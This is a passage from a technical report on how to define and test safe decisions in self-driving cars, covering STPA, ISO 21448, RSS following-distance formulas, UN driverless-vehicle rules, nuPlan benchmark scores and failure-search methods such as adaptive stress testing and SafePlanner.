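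However, STPA's division differs from the one between perception and decision logic, because Leveson and Thomas count predictions among a controller's beliefs. If the shuttle locates the cyclist correctly but wrongly predicts that she will leave the roundabout, an STPA analyst would record a flawed process model. In this report, the same error counts as a decision error, because prediction belongs to the decision logic. An engineer who sent every flawed process model to the perception team would therefore misassign this one.

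An STPA diagram can show several controllers, including people, unlike the table for a single robot. For a case like the San Francisco power cut, in which many cars waited for answers from the same remote staff, analysts could draw the cars and staff as one system and ask what happens when an answer comes too late.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Car makers have traditionally used ISO 26262, a standard that deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that could make the vehicle depart from it. For example, they might examine what happens if a computer failure stops a shuttle from braking. This approach does not cover a shuttle that works as its designers intended and still pulls out in front of a cyclist.

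A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It deals with hazards that can occur without a malfunction, because of "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the performance of a component. Its examples of causes include unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. The standard applies to driver assistance, fully automated driving, and remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions.

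The shuttle's decision errors can therefore fall under different standards:

| Reason for entering in front of the cyclist | Classification |
|---|---|
| A programmer wrote "five metres" instead of "five seconds" | Systematic software fault, ISO 26262 |
| The specification required waiting only for people less than two seconds away | Insufficiency of specification, ISO 21448 |
| A learned predictor is unreliable for cyclists who stay in the left-hand lane | Performance insufficiency, ISO 21448 |

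The boundary is partly a convention, since ISO acknowledges that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. But the two kinds of problem have to be found in different ways. Checking the code against the specification can reveal a wrong unit in the code but not a wrong threshold in the specification. Uber's one-second braking delay was a problem with the specification, because the software did what Uber had programmed it to do.

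ISO 21448 calls the circumstances that can set off a hazard "triggering conditions". For the learned predictor, the trigger is a cyclist who continues around the roundabout in the left-hand lane without signalling. The same predictor might work well for months if most cyclists in the area signalled, so engineers have to look for the weakness together with the circumstances that expose it. The standard's clauses on analysing and verifying planning algorithms are separate from those on sensors, so a developer following it would examine decision-making in its own right. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2025.

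### The hazards nobody thinks of

The main objection to all these methods is that analysts can list only what they can imagine. Waymo's engineers could have drawn up a table for every decision their cars make, but it would not have included a pickup towed backwards at an angle unless someone had thought of it.

The objection is weaker for combinations of circumstances that analysts have already listed. Once "blind corner" is on the list, an analyst who fills in the whole table has to consider a robot that detects the corner and continues anyway. This possibility is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a machine will avoid a hazard it has detected. STPA's four categories of unsafe action also prompt analysts to consider possibilities they might overlook. Analysts can still miss situations in which an action is unsafe, even though Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories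 are provably complete.

Filling in the whole table soon becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. With four options and n true-or-false facts, each of which the robot may be right or wrong about, there are 4 × 4ⁿ combinations: 16 for one fact, 4,096 for five and about 4.2 million for ten. Analysts have to leave out facts that seem irrelevant, and they can misjudge which ones are.

There is some evidence that the choice of method affects how much analysts find. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods: fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure mode and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each component's failure. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used the methods to identify safety requirements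 for software. STPA was the most effective but took the longest. The experiment did not include HAZOP or Decision Safety Analysis, and experienced engineers might get different results.

Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found and many more, with far less time and far fewer resources. The Stuttgart results contradict the claim about time, at least for beginners. Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is the most persuasive evidence in the handbook and a better test than counting hazards, because the accident shows that the hazard was real.

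Hawkins describes an analysis of a lane-centring system in which engineers applied seven HAZOP guide words to 24 functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. An STPA of the same system found more than 1,000 causal factors. The larger number doesn't mean that STPA found more hazards, because one malfunction can have many causes. Hawkins also notes that finding the causes in STPA depends heavily on the analysts' experience, since there is no systematic method for that step.

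None of these comparisons shows how many hazards all the methods missed. York's guidance therefore recommends that someone independent review the list of hazardous scenarios, or that engineers explore the scenarios in simulation. An independent reviewer might think of the towed pickup. A simulator can try combinations that nobody wrote down, but only with the kinds of objects and behaviour that someone built into it. ISO 21448 has a separate clause on the risk from unknown scenarios and calls for monitoring after vehicles go on sale, which can reveal cases that the analysts missed.

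## Defining what counts as a safe decision

A list of hazardous scenarios gives engineers situations to test, but they also need a criterion for judging what the system does in each one. Software engineers call this criterion a test oracle. Some programs have no usable oracle, which *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls the oracle problem. It affects search engines, because nobody can say exactly which results are correct, and it also affects autonomous systems.

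### One true position, many acceptable actions

Perception can be checked against the true value. If a car's software estimates that a cyclist is 12.5 metres from the crossing point and she is 12 metres from it, the error is half a metre. The decision that follows has no single correct answer to check against. At the roundabout, the car could brake gently and stop at the line, or it could slow to an average of 3 metres per second and reach the crossing point after five seconds, two seconds behind the cyclist. Both are safe, but an engineer who used a recording of a driver stopping as the correct answer would mark the second as an error.

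The right action also depends on what other people do. If the cyclist stops and waves the car on, a car that keeps waiting holds up traffic for no reason. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that this makes planning harder to validate than sensing. Engineers can check sensing against recordings of known scenes, but a recording can't show how people would have responded to a different decision.

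Partial oracles help testers judge whether a decision is safe. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one that calculates the nearest safe position ahead of the vehicle and accepts any control decision that brings the vehicle close to it. Metamorphic testing instead compares two runs of the same software. For example, if engineers make the road wet and change nothing else, the car should not approach the roundabout faster. PlanFuzz similarly checks that a harmless box beside the lane does not stop the car. But a car that pulls out in front of the cyclist on both wet and dry roads would pass the wet-road comparison, and calculating a "safe position" requires a definition of safety.

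### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye, is an attempt to define a safe decision. No car can be certain of avoiding every collision. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway, for example, can do nothing if another vehicle swerves into it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause a collision and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a collision whenever that is possible without causing another.

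For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The gap is safe if both cars can stop without touching. The minimum is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max), or zero if this is negative

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
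- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the reaction time.
- b_min is the least the rear car must brake after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

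Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 1 second, the minimum distance is 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 56.5 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it is 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 ≈ 40.4 metres.

Another driver can cut in and reduce the gap below the minimum, so fault under RSS depends on how the car behind responds. Suppose a car cuts in 45 metres ahead, also at 20 metres per second, and the reaction time is 1 second. During that second, the car behind may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 metres per second squared. It must then brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again. If it holds its speed for the first second and then brakes at 4 for half a second, its speed falls to 18 metres per second. The minimum distance is now 44 metres and the gap has grown to 45.5, so the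 car may stop braking. A car that kept its speed after the first second would break the rule even if there was no collision.

A car that always responds this way cannot hit the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. This is because the gap must become too short before any such collision, and the required braking from that moment is enough to stop in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane. The calculation stays simple in heavy traffic because each neighbouring vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car satisfies all the limits by obeying the lowest.

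### A verdict that depends on assumed values

The guarantee is only as reliable as the values in the formula. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the table shows whether a 45-metre gap still counts as safe when engineers change one value at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum distance | A gap of 45 m is |
|---|---|---|
| Original values, ρ = 1 s | 56.5 m | Too short |
| ρ = 0.8 s | 50.0 m | Too short |
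| ρ = 0.5 s | 40.4 m | Safe |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m | Safe |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | Too short |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m | Too short |

British drivers learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. That gap would be too short in every row except the fourth.

The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car is able to brake. Assuming a high b_max covers more cases but requires gaps too large for normal traffic flow. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the movements of road users, uses a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways. To avoid excessive caution, it infers acceleration and braking limits from how the surrounding vehicles have been moving. The inferred braking limit can be too low, because a driver who has braked gently for the last few minutes can still brake hard.

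Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set reasonable values for RSS's parameters. The choice is partly social, because RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this boundary depends on what a given society accepts.

The standards body IEEE addressed such assumptions in IEEE 2846, published in 2022. The standard describes common situations, such as following a vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must assume limits for in each one. In the vehicle-following situation, for example, the model must assume that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than some maximum, but the standard does not specify that maximum. In an overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or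 measurable rate of occurrence", and notes that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for a scenario.

The same overview shows how widely the values can differ. Pedestrians on a crosswalk averaged 1.5 metres per second in one study that the working group reviewed and 1.93 in another. The highest speed for someone running across a junction was 12.4 metres per second, about that of an Olympic sprint champion. If a car needs three seconds to pass, it must consider pedestrians within 4.5 metres of its path at the lowest of these speeds and within 37 metres at the highest. The working group found only two relevant values in regulations. A German rule allowed a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a UN rule on automated lane keeping treated braking above 5 as an emergency manoeuvre.

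A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes how to choose values for a particular setting. An amendment to IEEE 2846, published in May 2026, covers more scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026). The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. Developers therefore still choose most of the values.

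The standard also excludes errors of prediction and perception, according to the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*). Zoox's overconfident prediction about the car in Las Vegas would therefore need a separate check.

### Traffic rules as formulas

RSS deals with collisions, but a car must also obey speed limits, stop signs and police officers. Researchers express such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Halder and colleagues cite formal versions of the rules for motorways (2020), marine traffic (2021) and intersections (2022).

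Signal temporal logic is a variant for measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) also uses "since", which refers to the past. The earlier formula for an officer's hand signal uses "since" to require the car to wait if nobody has released it since the officer signalled "stop".

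A formula in this logic also yields a number, which *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls robustness. A positive number means that the car satisfied the rule, and its size shows by how much. The calculation works as follows:

- For a comparison such as "the gap is at least 50 metres", the margin is the gap minus 50.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin in the period.
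- For "eventually", it is the largest margin in the period.

Take the rule "if the gap becomes too short, restore it within three seconds". This is equivalent to requiring that, at every moment, the gap is long enough at some point in the next three seconds:

always [ eventually within 0 to 3 s ( gap − minimum distance ≥ 0 ) ]

Two cars each respond to another vehicle that has cut in. The table shows the gap minus the minimum distance, in metres.

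| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | −6 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Car B | −6 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

For car A, the largest value is 2 between 0 and 3 seconds, 5 between 1 and 4 seconds, and 5 between 2 and 5 seconds. The smallest of these is 2, so car A met the rule with a margin of 2 metres. For car B, the three values are −1, 2 and 5, so it broke the rule by 1 metre. A car that never braked and stayed 6 metres short would score −6.

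The margin is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose a car must keep a safe gap and obey the speed limit, and it has 2 metres to spare on the gap and 1 metre per second to spare on speed. The combined margin is the smaller number, 1. If engineers measure speed in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin becomes 3.6 and the combined margin becomes 2, although the car drove in the same way. Engineers therefore have to decide how many metres of gap should count the same as one kilometre per hour of speed.

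### Words that resist translation

Some safety rules change meaning when engineers translate them into formal logic. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) starts with the rule "never cause a collision in traffic". "Cause" has no ready definition in the logic, because deciding who caused a collision involves questions of liability. The paper suggests using "never be in a collision" within a set period instead. A program can check this, but a car waiting at a red light would break the rule if a lorry hit it from behind.

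"Reasonable" is even harder to define. Under the duty of care in tort law, people must take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case, and their answer changes over time. Engineers can replace the word with numbers, as RSS does, so that "keep a reasonable distance" becomes "keep 56.5 metres". This rule is exact, but it is reasonable only if the assumed values are. Engineers can also keep the word and have a person judge each case in its circumstances, but a person cannot review millions of simulated runs. Or they can build a model of a reasonable driver and compare the car's decisions with the model's.

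### A model driver as the yardstick

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, takes this third approach. It describes a competent and careful driver who takes a moment to recognise that another vehicle is cutting in, takes a further moment to start braking, and then brakes hard. If this driver could have avoided a collision, the automated car must avoid it too.

Suppose a vehicle cuts in ahead of a car that is travelling 10 metres per second faster. If the model driver starts braking after τ seconds and then slows at b metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 10τ + 10²/(2b) metres before the speeds match. With illustrative values of τ = 1.2 and b = 5, this is 22 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 25 metres would count as a failure, but one after a cut-in at 18 metres would not, because the model driver would have crashed too. If τ were 0.5 seconds, the distance would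 be 15 metres and a collision after the 18-metre cut-in would also count as a failure, so the result can depend on the assumed reaction time, as it can in RSS.

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. NIEON models a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is a stricter standard than the average person. The model's response time depends on how the situation develops, because people respond quickly when a danger is obvious and more slowly when it builds up gradually. This is more realistic than a fixed response time, but a reviewer has to trust a more complicated model, fitted to data on human behaviour.

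### Checkable rules or flexible comparison

The main argument for fixed rules is that anyone can check the result. Two reviewers who agree on the speeds and assumed values will both calculate 56.5 metres. A program can apply the same test to every simulated run, or to a car while it drives. Developers also know the criterion before they design the car.

But fixed rules can be too strict in traffic where drivers have to make room for each other. A car that leaves a 56.5-metre gap on a crowded motorway gives other drivers room to cut in, and it has to brake for each one that does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. Fixed rules can also fail to cover a situation. The following-distance formula would not keep a car out of floodwater, and there may be no rule for a police traffic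 break.

In principle, comparing the system with a competent driver covers these cases, since such a driver would turn back from deep water and stay behind the police cars. But Regulation 157's model and NIEON describe how people respond to a sudden conflict with another road user, so they can't be used to determine how long a driver should remember an officer's signal. To decide that, reviewers would have to rely on expert opinion or observe real drivers, who may disagree.

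Comparing automated cars with human drivers can also build human faults into the standard. A driver following one second behind another car at 20 metres per second leaves a 20-metre gap, which is enough only if the driver reacts within a second and brakes as hard as the car in front. A standard based on drivers who follow this closely would allow tailgating. A model such as NIEON excludes distraction and alcohol but keeps human reaction times, so an automated car that can respond much faster could pass without using that advantage. Fixed rules are better suited to following and braking, where the physics is simple and the assumptions are easy to state. For unusual situations, reviewers can at least ask how the car's decision compares with a human driver's.

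### The UN regulations of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement to which the United States belongs.

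The vote did not bring either into force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the first agreement six months to object. The UN Regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted that entry into force would take about a month. Each party to the second agreement has to start its own process for incorporating the rules, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives written reasons.

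Both instruments require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. UN News lists the main duties of manufacturers:

- run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible
- demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads
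- record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report performance after deployment.

According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on these duties and on a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to propose its own test oracle and persuade the authorities to accept it. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the human-driver level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would allow either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach, so two manufacturers could use different standards for the same junction.

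The US car industry supported adoption but objected to several parts of the draft. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) argued that nobody can yet measure the level of a competent and careful driver. It also criticised the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" for being absolute, and noted that traffic laws often call for judgement. The Alliance preferred a standard of "unreasonable risk", which is not much easier to measure, but it also asked for objective criteria for individual scenarios.

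The draft also contained at least one fixed rule, that a vehicle should stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance objected that help may be slow to arrive. The rule is appropriate for the Cruise accident, but perhaps not for the one in Scottsdale.

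## Testing decisions with perfect perception

Once engineers have a criterion for a safe decision, they can run a system and mark its failures. To find out whether a failure calls for repairs to perception or to the decision logic, they can give the decision logic the true state of the scene and check whether it makes the same mistake.

### Replaying a failure with the true state

Suppose a self-driving car pulls out in front of a cyclist at a roundabout during a road test. Engineers reconstruct where everyone actually was, usually by labelling the sensor recordings by hand or with slower, more accurate software, and then rerun the decision logic on the reconstruction. If the car still pulls out, it has made a decision error. If it waits, perception contributed to the failure.

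If the car still pulls out, the original perception may also have been wrong, in which case both parts need repair. If it waits, the decision logic may still be too sensitive to small errors that every sensor makes. Engineers can investigate this by correcting one fact at a time. Suppose the car waits for anyone less than five seconds away, and its world model showed the cyclist 13 metres from the crossing point, travelling at 2 metres per second, when she was 12 metres away, travelling at 4 metres per second.

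| Corrected facts | Calculated arrival | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13/2 = 6.5 s | Enter |
| Distance only | 12/2 = 6 s | Enter |
| Speed only | 13/4 = 3.25 s | Wait |
| Both | 12/4 = 3 s | Wait |

The speed error caused the failure, and the position error made no difference. The replay also has to start well before the failure, because the software predicts movement from earlier positions. Correcting only the last moment would leave the errors in those earlier positions.

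Engineers can also keep the perception software and replace the planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) did this with UniAD, an end-to-end driving model whose perception produces readable outputs such as objects and forecasts. Look ran each of sixteen textbook planners on those outputs in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of 436 scenarios. In 31 of the 182, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception software, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause remains unknown. Running both planners on the simulator's true object positions could have separated the crashes caused by perception from those caused by planning, but Look did not do this.

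The 31 cases show that the perception was good enough for safe driving, but not that it was accurate, since a more cautious planner can drive safely even with a wrong world model. The textbook planner started more slowly than UniAD's, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second compared with 3.5. But its advantage was largest in the scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so caution alone does not explain the result.

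### Recorded road users do not react

A replay is reliable until the tested car does something different from the recorded one. Suppose the recorded driver continued through a junction, but the new software brakes. The car behind still follows its recorded path and hits the tested car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. The collision reported by the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the decision to brake was unsafe.

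nuPlan, a widely used simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, gives planners recorded object positions instead of sensor data. *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced it, cites earlier evidence that most interventions in such simulations happen because the other vehicles do not react. Objects can also appear suddenly in front of a planner that drives faster than the recorded human did.

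nuPlan therefore offers a second mode, in which the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, warn that replayed vehicles are too aggressive, because they ignore the tested car, while IDM vehicles are too passive. A failure in replayed traffic may therefore be a false alarm, and a success among IDM vehicles may have been too easy.

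The recorded human path scores 94 out of 100 when the other vehicles follow their recordings but only 80 when they react, presumably because the path cannot adapt to their new movements. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that a planner based on IDM may have an unfair advantage in the reactive mode, since the traffic follows the same assumptions as the planner.

### Good imitation and bad driving

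In an open-loop test, the simulator compares the planner's intended path with the path a human took, but the car never follows the plan. At each step, the planner starts again from the human's position. If a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the left every half second, its open-loop error is 10 centimetres each time, which looks excellent. In a 15-second closed-loop test, where the car does follow the plan, 30 such errors add up to 3 metres and put the car in the next lane.

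Dauner and colleagues ran both kinds of test on several planners, using 1,118 nuPlan scenarios known as Val14. The closed-loop scores below are for reactive traffic.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network that extends the car's motion along the route | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Network trained on recorded driving | 82 | 50 |
| IDM | Hand-written formula | 38 | 77 |
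| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score in the comparison, although it received no information about other road users. It can predict where a human would go because drivers mostly follow the route. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver, which was safe but lowered its open-loop score.

The researchers also showed that a planner can raise its open-loop score without driving differently. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan. When they added a network that adjusted PDM-Closed's plan beyond those two seconds, the planner's open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while its closed-loop score stayed at 92. When the network adjusted the whole plan, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score fell to 58.

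Look's experiments suggest that open-loop and closed-loop tests still rank planners differently. Of four methods for planning a trajectory along the intended route, the dynamic window approach, which picks from short arcs that the car can drive, had the largest open-loop error on the nuScenes dataset but the second-highest closed-loop score on nuPlan.

Even in closed loop, many planners that imitate human driving do worse when traffic reacts. *DriveMLP* (2026) hypothesizes that the positions of other vehicles in recordings partly reveal what the human driver was about to do, and that a network can learn to rely on this clue. The clue disappears when the other vehicles respond to the network's own driving. Consistent with this, Look lists the reinforcement-learning policy *CaRL* (2025) at 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, a much smaller drop than for most imitation planners.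 The hypothesis is otherwise untested, and this comparison cannot confirm it because the two kinds of planner differ in more than their training.

### Current scores with true positions

nuPlan's closed-loop score ranges from 0 to 100. A serious failure, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, usually reduces a scenario's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average for progress, time to collision, speed and comfort. interPlan is an extension with rarer situations, such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, compare planners on both.

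| Planner | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (chooses between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*) | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |
| FlowDrive* (learned, with added rules) | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive (learned) | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
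| Recorded human path | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |

The drop in scores from Val14 to interPlan is the clearest sign of weak decisions, since the planners receive object positions in both. Mosaic scored 86.16 with jaywalking pedestrians, but 26.85 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle and 17.85 in construction zones. PDM-Closed scored zero in scenes with crashed cars. Its 15 candidate paths stay within a metre of the lane's centre, so none of them goes around the crashed cars, and *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) explains that the car brakes and remains stationary if every path would cause a violation.

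Comparing interPlan scores across papers is unreliable. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score of 57.25 for its planner, but it gives Diffusion Planner 52.90, more than twice the figure in the table. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 38.35 for its planner, and its figure for Diffusion Planner agrees with the table. The set of scenarios also varies. Le Large and colleagues used 80, while *G2DP* (2026) describes a version of interPlan with 335.

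An average score can also hide the most important failures. Mosaic scored zero in 17 of the 1,118 Val14 scenarios in reactive traffic. Those zeros account for only 1.5 of the 5.8 points it lost, so a planner could raise its average more by driving slightly more smoothly in every scenario than by eliminating them. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan with more realistic reactive traffic, therefore also reports the share of scenarios with a score above zero. For Mosaic on Val14, that share would be 98.5%.

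CARLA can supply the exact position of every object in its simulated world, but many of its tests measure perception and decisions together. Bench2Drive, for example, evaluates end-to-end models there in closed loop, so a low score does not show whether perception or decision-making failed. Dauner and colleagues note that earlier experiments in CARLA showed that open-loop results can have little correlation with closed-loop driving.

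### Searching for failures

A fixed set of scenes can reveal only the failures that those scenes happen to trigger. Engineers can instead let a program look for new ones:

1. Describe a scene by numbers that the program can change, such as the cyclist's speed and starting distance.
2. Run the scene in a closed-loop simulation.
3. Score how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement.
4. Change the numbers, favouring scenes that came closest, and run the simulation again.

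Suppose the software enters the roundabout whenever the cyclist is more than three seconds from the crossing point, but the car needs four seconds to clear it. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second. The margin is the time between the car clearing the crossing point and the cyclist reaching it.

| Run | Cyclist's distance | Arrival | Decision | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 7.5 s | Enter | 3.5 s |
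| 2 | 20 m | 5 s | Enter | 1 s |
| 3 | 10 m | 2.5 s | Wait | No conflict |
| 4 | 15 m | 3.75 s | Enter | −0.25 s: collision |

The margin shrinks over the first two runs, so the program tries shorter distances. The third distance is too short, because the car fails only when the cyclist starts between 12 and 16 metres away. If the program picked distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, 4% of its runs would find the fault. If a failure depended on four numbers, and each had to fall in a window covering 4% of its range, random choice would find it about once in 390,000 runs.

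The scenes the program finds depend on the score. A search that only minimises distance may produce many scenes in which another driver rams the tested car. It may also stop at a near miss if every small change makes the score worse, so most programs keep several different scenes and occasionally make large changes.

### The likeliest failure

A search that minimises distance can find a collision that depends on a series of unlikely events. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure instead. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

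The method treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as how a pilot responds or manoeuvres, and a statistical model gives its probability. The total reward for one simulated encounter is:

reward = Σ log(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a failure − penalty for the distance by which it missed one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among encounters that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward. Suppose one collision requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.01 each, and another requires three with a probability of 0.2 each. The first has a joint probability of 0.000001 and a logarithm sum of −13.8, while the second has a joint probability of 0.008 and a logarithm sum of −4.8. The second collision earns the higher reward, and engineers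 should normally repair its cause first. The distance term guides the program before it has found any failure.

For ACAS X, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The system issues a sequence of instructions as an encounter develops, and each one changes what the pilots do next. The researchers therefore needed to search whole sequences, because they would miss failures that build up gradually if they only checked a table of single decisions.

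The accuracy of the ranking depends on the probability model. If real pilots ignore an instruction ten times as often as the model assumes, the program will rank failures that involve an unresponsive pilot too low. Finding the most likely failure also does not give the total probability of failure, because thousands of less likely encounters may together contribute more to it.

### SafePlanner

The searches described so far need no information about how the tested software works. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the source code of Apollo 7.0 to decide which situations to create. Apollo's planner first classifies the traffic situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light. Each scene has stages, such as stopping and creeping forward, and each stage runs tasks that calculate the path.

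The researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code but could test only 30, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary information. They combined these 30 with 32 ways in which one other vehicle could behave, such as cutting in from the left while braking, to produce 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best-scoring candidates, expanded these into 20,635 tests. The score combined the average distance to the other vehicle, the distance from the lane's centre and the difference between the car's heading and the lane's. Using the average distance is a weakness because a near miss lasting half a second hardly affects the average over a whole drive.

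SafePlanner counted a test as hazardous if the car collided, stood still for too long or failed its mission. It found 520 hazardous behaviours, or 2.5% of the tests. At least 407 of them were standstills or failed missions, so most did not involve a collision, but they can still be dangerous. In 157 cases, the car failed to complete a fallback manoeuvre, either an emergency stop or an emergency pull-over. In 65 of those, it kept changing its planned stopping place.

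Kim and colleagues traced several failures to specific lines of reasoning in the code:

- Apollo refused a lane change because the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart. Its limit was half the width of each lane plus a buffer, or 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres. The car was 8 centimetres over the limit, and it stopped without telling anyone why.
- At a stop sign, Apollo placed a virtual wall in front of the car, which only its stop-sign scene could remove. The car recalculated its route after its front had crossed the line. Apollo then classified the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again.
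- Apollo detected a stopped vehicle reliably only from about 20 metres away. The car needed about 6.5 metres to stop, but its path optimiser gave priority to comfort, did not brake fully, and the car crashed.

SafePlanner runs all of Apollo in a simulator, so it does not provide perfect perception, as the last case shows. The late detection was a perception problem, but the car still had three times the distance it needed. Replaying the 520 cases with true positions would show how many came from decisions alone.

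To measure how thoroughly they had tested the planner, the researchers counted which parts of its code had run. Excluding code they considered unreachable or outside their scope, the tests covered 83.63% of its functions and 63.22% of its decision outcomes, such as the "yes" and "no" branches of a condition. One stage for creeping forward in a right turn never ran, because the car's speed settings always caused Apollo to skip it. High coverage cannot rule out errors in the code that ran, or show whether the planner is missing a rule.

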